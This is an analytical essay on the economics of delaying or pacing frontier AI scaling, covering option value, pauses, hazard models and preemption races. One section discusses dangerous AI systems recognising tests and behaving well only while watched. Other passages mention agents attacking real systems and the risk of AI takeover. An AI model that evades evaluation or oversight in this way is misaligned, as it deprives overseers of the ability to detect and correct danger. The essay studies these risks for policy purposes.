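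Surprisingly, a better technology spreads more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology useful sooner, so the first sectors adopt it sooner. But damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so it also grows faster for any sector that is trapped. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71, while damage that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500. Faster growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them.

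This second comparison depends heavily on the discount rate being barely higher than the growth rate. At a discount rate of 6%, with everything else unchanged, the faster technology reaches full adoption in about year 24 and the slower one in year 31, so the paradox disappears within the period that matters. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), makes a narrower claim than the draft. It limits the result to damages that are "large and proportional" to productivity and calls the best adoption path "typically" convex, meaning it usually accelerates.

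Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so a sector that should be among the last to adopt could be among the first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can help to let low-risk sectors choose freely while the others wait.

All of this assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. They concede that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

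### When use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing. In his two-period model, society adopts a share x of AI in the first period. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit of b per period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and each unit also causes damage of d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, society finds out before the second period with probability x, so the chance of finding out rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption. Second-period payoffs are discounted by a factor of δ.

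If society can reverse adoption, full adoption followed by a second decision is worth:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). With b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.32. Without learning, society should adopt only if μ is below b/d, or 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.32, AI does more harm than good on average, but society should still adopt it fully for one period to learn its effects. At μ = 0.25, society expects to lose 0.25 in the first period and gain 0.675 in the second, after discounting.

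If adoption is irreversible, society can still expand in the second period but can't retreat. The expected payoff is then:

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of what society learns. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody has learned anything, and zero when x is 1, because there is nothing left to hold back. As long as the best share lies between 0 and 1 and adoption is worth starting at all, it is:

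x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)]

With the same figures and μ = 0.15, this gives 0.73. These formulas correct algebraic slips in Gans's January 2024 draft. The draft's version of the second formula gives 1.03 in this example, which would mean full adoption, and the draft's cutoff for reversible adoption is 0.46 instead of 0.32.

For comparison with the corrected results, the last column shows the results for lab learning, under the assumption that research catches 60% of harmful technologies whether or not anyone uses them.

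| Probability of harm (μ) | No learning | Use informs, reversible | Use informs, irreversible | Research informs, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption. This is clearly true if adoption is reversible. If it isn't, learning from use brings the decisions of optimists and pessimists closer together. At μ = 0.15, it slows down an optimist who would otherwise adopt everything, and at μ = 0.22, it leads a pessimist to adopt some. Above about μ = 0.23, irreversible adoption isn't worth starting even to learn from it. In the draft, this limit is 0.27.

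In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption, so the millionth user adds as much to that chance as the first. That seems unlikely for most harms. If the chance were √x instead, the best irreversible share at μ = 0.15 would fall from 0.73 to 0.57. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he describes as not unprecedented. His argument doesn't apply to a system that could do its full damage during the trial.

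He explains well where research is likely to fall short. Laboratory tests work when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many medicines and building materials do. They are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, a generative AI system might discourage students at first but later give them better ways to learn, and a short trial would show only the discouragement.

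Faster adoption of AI might not reveal its later effects sooner. If every school adopted the system in the same year, researchers would have no schools without it for comparison, so they would learn more from a trial in some schools. Graham-Tomasi observed that, with natural resources, people often learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the case for holding back. Acemoglu and Lensman mention secondary education as an area where schools might be unable to go back even if AI turned out to harm learning.

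### Some information needs both

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses a model with both kinds of learning to argue for an adjustable cap on how fast a technology can grow. In the model, people learn more as the technology grows and as time passes at any given size. Some information requires both growth and time, since a side effect may become visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough. New information can also change how people interpret what they saw at a smaller scale.

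A laboratory that scaled quickly would then reach a larger size before seeing the delayed effects of the smaller one, while a laboratory that never scaled would see no effects at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a company that grows more slowly than it could keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives later, but loses some benefit if the technology turns out to be good.

*An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who always receives some noisy information about a project and gets better information after investing more. Under certain conditions on how quickly the information improves, the best strategy is to invest gradually, adding money only when confidence in the project reaches a new high and never withdrawing any. For a laboratory, this would mean expanding after good results, staying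 the same size after poor ones, and not expanding merely because time has passed.

### How people have found out about AI risks

For AI, the kind of learning depends on the scaling step. OpenAI found the preliminary evidence of Astra's "critical" cyber capabilities by studying Astra-class models. It could have predicted some of this from earlier models, but it couldn't test Astra before training it, so the information depended at least partly on training. It didn't depend on wider use, because the company could restrict the model to secure research environments once it had the evidence.

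Developers can learn some things about a model's benefits only by releasing it. For example, OpenAI probably would not have learned what customers would pay for by waiting longer to release GPT-4.5, which it later discontinued.

Research on existing models has also revealed a lot. Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents in the records of tests it had already run, some of them months after they happened, and its follow-up work didn't require a more capable system. A laboratory that had waited in May and used the time to read its own records could have learned something important.

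However, these incidents are only partly an example of independent learning, because people learned how the models treat real systems from accidentally using them on such systems.

The reported fault in Fable 5 is a clearer case of something people could have learned without scaling, because Anthropic could reproduce it in the much weaker Haiku 4.5. But the government acted only after researchers had tried the technique on a stronger model.

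These cases are few, and companies choose what to disclose, so they can't show what share of AI risks people could discover by waiting. They do suggest that people would learn more from a delay between training and wider use than from a delay before training. Suppose half of dangerous systems share a fault with existing models, and research on existing models catches 60% of those. The other half have a danger new to the larger model, which such research never catches. A delay before training then has a detection rate of 0.3 and is worth 62, barely more than the 60 from scaling at once. If tests on the finished model catch 60% of both kinds, a delay after training is worth 74.

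This calculation assumes that training and testing are themselves harmless, which was not quite true in 2026. If a model might be dangerous even inside the laboratory, the information from training may come too late, as it does when a pilot project itself causes the entire loss.

### When a system recognises the test

Extra time for testing is less useful if systems can recognize a test, as Bengio and colleagues report they increasingly can. A dangerous system that recognized one might behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

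Suppose a test would catch 80% of dangerous systems if none of them recognised it, but they recognise it half of the time and then behave safely. The detection rate falls to 40%, and the quasi-option value of waiting for the result falls from 32 to 16. If dangerous systems recognised the test more than about 69% of the time, the result would no longer justify a loss of 10 from the delay. Repeating the test might not help, because a system that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

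A laboratory that didn't know about the problem would also be too confident after a pass. It would think the probability of danger had fallen from 10% to 2.2%, when it had fallen only to 6.3%. If a dangerous system would cause a loss of 2,000, the laboratory would scale up after the pass, even though doing so has an expected value of about −31.

Models can also mistake real use for a test, as in the case of the harmful software package. Their behavior is also inconsistent. The research model that stopped its attack on a real target usually continued in the re-runs. One reassuring observation, in a test or in real use, is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave next time.

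Learning from real use becomes more attractive by comparison when tests are less reliable. Suppose a test catches 40% of dangerous systems and careful monitoring of a 10% pilot catches 60%. If harm is proportional to scale, the pilot is worth 72.6 and waiting for the test is worth 66. But if a dangerous system causes the whole loss even at small scale, the pilot is worth 51 however good the monitoring is, because the warning comes after the harm. A small release may also give no protection against the systems most able to hide a danger from their testers.

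## When waiting carries its own danger

So far we have assumed that a delay changes only what the laboratory knows, and that the system is equally dangerous in both periods. In practice, researchers would also use the delay to try to make the system safer. Meanwhile, events elsewhere could make the same scaling step more dangerous, or cause harm that the new system would have prevented.

### Finding danger and removing it

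Testing tells a laboratory whether a particular system is dangerous, and the quasi-option value measures what that knowledge is worth. *Mitigation* is work that makes a system less likely to be dangerous in the first place. Suppose a period of mitigation cuts the chance of danger in the base case from 10% to 5%, but the laboratory still can't tell whether its own system is dangerous. Scaling in the second period is then worth:

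0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75

Scaling now is worth 60, so the laboratory should wait, even though the quasi-option value is zero. Waiting gives up only 10, so any mitigation that brings the chance of danger below 8% would justify the delay.

A delay may well produce both mitigation and learning:

| Chance of danger after the delay | Value of waiting if tests catch nothing | If they catch half of dangerous systems | If they catch all |
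|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| 5% | 75 | 85 | 95 |

Mitigation adds 25 to the value of waiting if the laboratory has no tests, but only 5 if its tests are perfect. A perfect test is worth 40 without mitigation and 20 with it, because there is less danger left to find. Estimating the two benefits separately and adding them up therefore overstates the value of waiting.

Mitigation also counts in favour of waiting only if it requires waiting. If the laboratory could halve the danger without waiting, scaling now would be worth 85, compared with 75 from waiting. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. In that model, only a further reduction, below 51%, would count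 in favour of delay.

### The case for slowing down in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his case for slowing down mostly on mitigation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying these dangers would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two to work on alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

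In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, but not for slower development. He changed his mind because AI began to speed up AI research across the industry and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing altogether, but asks for laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet.

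Amodei gives a good reason to think safety research is more productive than it was in 2023, but he doesn't estimate how productive it is, and the case for delay depends on that. If waiting reduced the payoff by 40, instead of by 10 as in the base case, mitigation alone would have to cut the danger from 10% to below 2% to justify waiting. His argument could also support a later slowdown, since researchers might learn even more from next year's models.

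Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. Somebody without a stake in the race should therefore estimate how much a delay would improve safety, though the objection doesn't show that a delay would be useless.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI progress, lists four options:

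- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, enforced, for example, by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (for example, 70%) and for published safety research (25%)
- a rule that AI research may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier
- a limit on the existential risk each company may cause, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

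The group thinks the risk limit would be best if assessors could judge risk well, because companies would then slow down most when the danger was greatest. Fixed shares of computing power would provide most of their extra time while systems were still fairly weak. The group would prefer that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety work.

The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the *Automated Coder*. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today.

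The proposal includes an example in which AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from the Automated Coder to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time is 75%, and a well-run risk limit reduces it to about 40%. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

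### How a delay could make the next step worse

If there is no mitigation and tests catch half of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 70, which is 10 more than scaling now. But if the chance of danger rose from 10% to 13.3% during the delay, waiting would be worth only 60, the same as scaling now.

The quasi-option value would meanwhile rise from 20 to about 27, because there would be more danger for the test to detect. Someone looking only at that number would conclude that the case for waiting had become stronger.

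A pause could increase the danger by causing a loss of safety expertise. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a paper on AI far more capable than people, lists this among many ways a pause could backfire. A campaign for a pause might lead AI companies and their supporters to unite in opposition, leaving safety researchers with less money and influence. If a pause came too early and people judged it pointless, they might also refuse a later one that would have been more useful.

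Bostrom, a philosopher, offers these as possibilities and gives no evidence of how likely they are. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives a reason to expect the opposite, since people who work on AI risk could use a longer period to build their resources and understanding. The effect would depend largely on the kind of pause. A pause that required companies to devote a quarter of their computing power to published safety research would probably create jobs for safety researchers, while one that sent all computing power to customers would leave those researchers with little for their work.

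Unused computing power could also accumulate. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a laboratory that paused for a year and then returned to the trend would make the whole jump at once, skipping the intermediate models that might have revealed a problem. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could lead to a very fast burst of progress if an international agreement to slow down collapsed. The group worries less about this happening after a slowdown in one country, which it expects to be shorter anyway.

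The jump at the end of a pause isn't inevitable. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. A laboratory could also restart with a model only slightly larger than its last one, by choice or because the law required it. Since the danger comes from how a pause ends, anyone who proposes a pause can reduce the danger by planning the restart in advance.

### State hazard and step hazard

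Whether a sudden jump in capability is worse than a gradual climb depends on where the danger comes from. *State hazard* grows with the time a system exists, for example because a model has more chances to escape control the longer it is in use. *Step hazard* comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model.

Suppose existing systems carry a state hazard of 0.2% a month, and the next increase in capability carries a step hazard of 3% however long it takes. The total risk is about 5.4% if the increase takes one year and about 7.8% if it takes two. Slowing down helps only if safety work in the extra year reduces the risk by more than the 2.4 points that the year adds. A pause prevents any step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

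Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses this distinction to ask what a regulator can promise about risk and delay. In the model, capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that dominates top experts. The hazard, or rate at which catastrophe occurs per month, is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of a system with capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the rate at which capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both hazards for every later system. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 1 − e^(−H).

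At full speed, the laboratory uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 of the 18 months.

Gan takes the 75% risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example. The model also needs a figure for how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan interprets the example's 40% risk as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. A month of research at the usual 5% share then removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The fall from 75% to 40% is therefore an input to the model, not evidence of what a pause can achieve.

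### What a regulator could promise

Gan considers a regulator who wants to promise that risk will not exceed about 1.6% per month for each of three companies, and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit stands in for the lead over a foreign rival.

Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge by the end:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
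2. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
3. The laboratory has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. It therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, because 17.2/30 is about 0.57.

This is a minimum, since the laboratory also needs some computing power to develop the system. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work. Under the policy of learning first and then repeating the development path, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and keep using the rest for safety research.

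| Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 1) | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 or more | Yes, by learning first |

At the fitted productivity, this policy leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At a lower productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk, and the risk at full speed would be slightly above 75%.

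In this model, development always continues to the end. Nobody decides against building a system after learning that it is dangerous, so the whole reduction in risk comes from mitigation and none of it is quasi-option value.

Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is this small because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes near the end, when service has resumed. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could instead choose 7.5 months of learning, followed by continued service for customers. They would then lose 4.1% of the value over five years, and a risk of about 8% would remain.

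In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months under every rule. But a laboratory that served no customers for two and a half years would have no obvious way to pay for the new chips. If its computing power stopped growing, repeating the development path would take a larger share of it. The 13% figure is therefore probably too low, unless a government or very patient investors paid for the expansion.

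The policy also depends on safety knowledge from today's AI systems protecting much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as systems improved, research would have to be more productive than the fitted value implies for the policy to work. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the policy, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts.

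Other estimates of the risk are much lower than 75%. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. Using these estimates as the full-speed risk doesn't change the productivity bounds, because the ceiling falls in proportion. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the bounds would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the cost to customers would rise from 13% to 43%.

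### Accumulated compute in Gan's model

In Gan's model, accumulated computing power can make a pause safer. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The laboratory has more computing power when it resumes, so it passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster, which reduces its exposure to state hazard. The laboratory also makes up some of the lost time and finishes only about 5 months late. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, because the existing system would already be too dangerous to keep for another year.

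Slowing down steadily does worse if safety research achieves nothing. Minimum compute shares that delay the end by a year raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 percentage points, because most of the extra time comes late, when state hazard is highest.

The result for early pauses assumes that the hazard of each step depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. People who worry about accumulated compute would reject that assumption. Gan acknowledges that if faster progress were disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk. Their worry therefore depends on whether a jump is more dangerous than the same gain made in small steps. That seems likely if people learn from intermediate models, as the AI Futures Project and Amodei both hope they will.

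### When a later pause is better

Gan also gives a formula for the value of a short pause at any point. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, w the monthly hazard of standing still, and m the safety knowledge gained per month. A month's pause reduces total hazard by about:

mA − w

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, so a one-month pause is well worth taking. As development proceeds, the new knowledge has less remaining hazard to reduce, and pausing becomes more dangerous. With safety research at its usual share, a pause after month 15.9 does more harm than good.

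An early pause can still be the wrong choice, for two reasons. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, and early knowledge may lose its value. Gan tests both for a 12-month pause in which all the computing power normally spent on capability goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to begin | Fall in risk from beginning at once | Fall in risk from beginning in the best month |
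|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

In these cases, waiting to pause is clearly better only if both things happen, and then by only about 3 points. But month 0 is when the Automated Coder arrives, so the table doesn't show that laboratories should have paused in 2026. A later pause may also come too late to keep a promise about monthly risk, because at full speed the hazard passes Gan's ceiling in month 13.

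Bostrom is more favourable to late pauses. He expects safety work to make rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers have the finished system, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is worth speeding up the earlier work so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

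This fits the earlier calculation, in which testing a finished model taught the laboratory more than studying existing ones. But it requires that the laboratory can safely keep the finished system while working on it. In Gan's scenario, the nearly finished system at full speed has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month, even if nobody develops it further. Bostrom's basic model has no such hazard, and the main harm from waiting is that people continue to die of ordinary causes. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about whether a dangerous system can do damage before anyone releases it.

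### Other dangers continue during the delay

Some dangers unrelated to AI continue while a laboratory waits, and a more capable system might help to prevent a pandemic or a war. Suppose again that tests catch half of dangerous systems, so that waiting yields a gain of 10. A 2.5% chance of another disaster during the delay cancels that gain, if the disaster would also cause a loss of 400 and the new system would have prevented it.

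*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives a rule for this trade-off in deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. In the model, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction until it deploys a superintelligent system, which either destroys or protects it. Humanity should wait as long as the chance of a safe deployment is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the background risk is reducing its chance of survival.

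Let x be the background risk per year, and k the rate at which safety work lowers the deployment risk r. The best time to deploy is when:

r = x / (k + x)

In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the deployment risk by 10% a year. Waiting is then best until the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%.

Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than humanity's. If it thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, by the same formula it should deploy once the risk from deploying fell to about 9%. Publishing a safety technique could then increase the danger to humanity. If the technique lowered the risk from 15% to 8%, for example, the government would deploy at once, although humanity should wait until the risk fell to 1%.

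### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live without it. With it, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and live about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when:

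(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits come from comparing now with never, the same comparison that made ordinary cost-benefit analysis misleading in the forest example. Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety work is reducing the risk. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If nobody discounts the future, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk r has fallen to:

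r = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

For a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone, this gives:

| Fall in risk each year | k | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 50% | None |
| 5% | 0.05 | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0.11 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Bostrom notes the same pattern in his results. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the system safe and slow progress isn't worth waiting for.

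He also finds that diminishing returns to extra years of life generally lengthen the wait, because people become less willing to gamble the life they have. The prospect of a much better life after the launch shortens it. Giving priority to people who are worse off also shortens it, because the old and the sick have less time to wait.

The most important objection is about whose lives the calculation should include. With safety progress of 10% a year, Binder would wait until the risk was about 1%, while Bostrom's assumptions favour launching at a risk of 19%. Their formulas are almost the same, but the background danger in Binder's is human extinction, at 0.1% a year, and in Bostrom's it is the death of individuals, at 2.5% a year. Someone who thinks extinction is bad partly because it prevents future generations should use a figure much closer to Binder's.

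In his foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and he leaves the risk to humanity's long-term survival for later work. When a LessWrong reader questioned the paper's focus on existing people, the reply was that the paper doesn't present this as the correct view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for rushing, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading seems fair for some of Bostrom's scenarios, but his conclusion also includes a pause at the end.

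Bostrom's constant death rate also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model assumes 2.5%, because it spreads deaths evenly over time when most people will die decades from now. At a launch risk of 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile in the model only if it cuts the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points. With the actual death rate, a cut of about 0.6 points would be enough. Most people alive today would still die during a delay of several decades, so the correction mainly strengthens the case for short delays.

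A slowdown also need not stop medical progress. The AI Futures Project's options would let companies keep serving customers with existing models, which medical researchers could use. Bostrom agrees that if effective anti-ageing treatments came from another source, it could be best to wait considerably longer. The loss of 10 from waiting in the base case already includes deaths during the delay, so nobody should count them again as an extra danger.

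Another version of Bostrom's model separates learning from mitigation. Nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so even a fairly dangerous system usually passes. The tests are still useful because the decision-maker can launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

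## When a rival may scale first

The analysis so far has assumed that a laboratory that waits still has the same choice in the second period. If a rival scales during the delay, that choice is gone. The rival collects the benefits, and if the system is dangerous, the harm falls on everyone, including the laboratory that waited. *Preemption* means acting early because a rival may act first and remove the benefit of waiting. It is probably the most common practical objection to slowing down. The objection is a good one from a laboratory's point of view, but from society's only if the rival is more dangerous than the laboratory.

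### An option held in common

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed preemption in 1985 with a model of two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. For example, suppose a market is growing, and the first firm to enter gains 10 if it enters today, 25 next year, 40 the year after or 50 in the third year, all in today's terms. The second firm gains 10 no matter when the first enters.

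A firm with the market to itself would wait three years and gain 50. If it has a rival and plans to wait three years, the rival will enter after two. Each firm therefore plans to enter slightly before the other, which moves the first entry earlier until entering first is worth only 10, the same as entering second. In this example, the first entry happens today. Both firms end up with 10, so neither gets any value from being able to wait, which was worth 40 to a single firm.

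Models that combine rivalry with uncertainty, which economists call *option games*, don't all predict a rush. In Helen Weeds's 2002 model, discoveries come at random, so a firm that invests first may still lose, and its investment may provoke its rival to invest too. Both firms may therefore hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Weeds's comparison of these firms to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. In the growing market, suppose early entry would bring the rival in at once and leave each firm with at most 20, while entering together in the third year would give each 30. Neither firm would then gain by entering early.

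A rival therefore shortens the wait only if the firm that moves first can keep most of its gains. Many people expect this of very capable AI, because a leading system might speed up work on its successor.

### A rival in the base case

Let r be the chance that a rival scales while the laboratory waits, and suppose again that waiting reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous. If the rival holds off, waiting is worth 90. If the rival scales, the laboratory gets none of the benefits and still faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 400. Waiting is then worth:

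90(1 − r) − 40r = 90 − 130r

Scaling now is still worth 60, so the laboratory should scale first if r is above about 0.23.

The rival reduces the advantage of waiting in two ways. Information is useful only if nobody has taken the step yet, so the quasi-option value falls from 40 to 40(1 − r). The expected loss from delay rises from 10 to 10 + 90r, because the laboratory may lose the whole benefit and not just the first period's. Even a small r matters if tests are imperfect. When r is 0.1, the detection rate has to exceed 0.53 to justify waiting, compared with 0.25 without a rival.

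For society, it makes no difference who collects the benefits. If the rival is as careful as the laboratory, its scaling step is worth 60 to society, the same as the laboratory's own. Waiting is worth 90 − 30r, which is never less than 60. If the rival's system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, its step is worth only 10, and waiting is worth 90 − 80r. Waiting is then worse than scaling now if r is above 0.375.

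| Chance that the rival scales (r) | Waiting, for the laboratory | Waiting, for society, if the rival is equally careful | Waiting, for society, if the rival's danger is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 84 | 74 |
| 0.4 | 38 | 78 | 58 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 72 | 42 |
| 1 | −40 | 60 | 10 |

If the rival is equally careful and r is 0.4, the laboratory has a good commercial reason to scale first, but society would be better off if it waited. Anyone who defends scaling by arguing that a worse developer would otherwise do it has to show that the other developer is both likely to scale and more dangerous.

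They also have to show that going first would stop the other developer, which is an assumption behind these figures. If the rival would scale anyway, its danger is present whether the laboratory scales or waits, and the laboratory's limit for r rises from 0.23 to one third. For society, if the second system added danger but no new benefit, waiting would be better at any r, even with the careless rival.

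### Whether greater danger deters a race

One might expect rivals to stop racing once the possible disaster is large enough. Tan, in a paper first circulated in 2025 and revised in May 2026, argues that they would not. Two players race to deploy AGI, which has a value of V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. S is the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are:

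- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from disaster, D, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better than coming second once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π]. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

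Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.9, and the winner takes everything. The players start racing when V reaches about 11. If each player would lose 400 in a disaster, deployment is worthwhile only when V reaches 56. If each would lose 4,000, V has to reach 456, but the race still starts at about 11.

In the base case, the loss L drops out completely only if the rival is certain to scale. Scaling now is worth 100 − 0.1L, and waiting is worth 90(1 − r) − 0.1Lr. Waiting is therefore better if:

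L > (100 + 900r)/(1 − r)

| Chance that the rival scales (r) | Waiting is better if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.23 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1,100 |
| 0.9 | 9,100 |
| 0.99 | 99,100 |
| 1 | never better |

If the rival has any chance of holding back, waiting is better when the loss is large enough, because the laboratory might avoid the disaster. But Tan is right that the required loss can be enormous. Scaling now has a negative expected value if L is above 1,000, but with an r of 0.9, a laboratory facing a loss of 5,000 would still scale, because it would expect to lose 400 by scaling and 441 by waiting.

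A laboratory has even more reason to scale first if it thinks itself safer than its rival. Tan calls this extra reason the "saviour premium" and finds examples of it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In the base case, a laboratory that gives its own system a 10% chance of being dangerous and its rival's a 20% chance will scale first if r is above 0.18, instead of 0.23. If it also thinks the rival is more likely than not to scale, no loss is large enough to make it wait, because it puts the chance of danger above 10% if it waits and at 10% if it scales first. A larger loss widens the gap in expected harm between the two choices.

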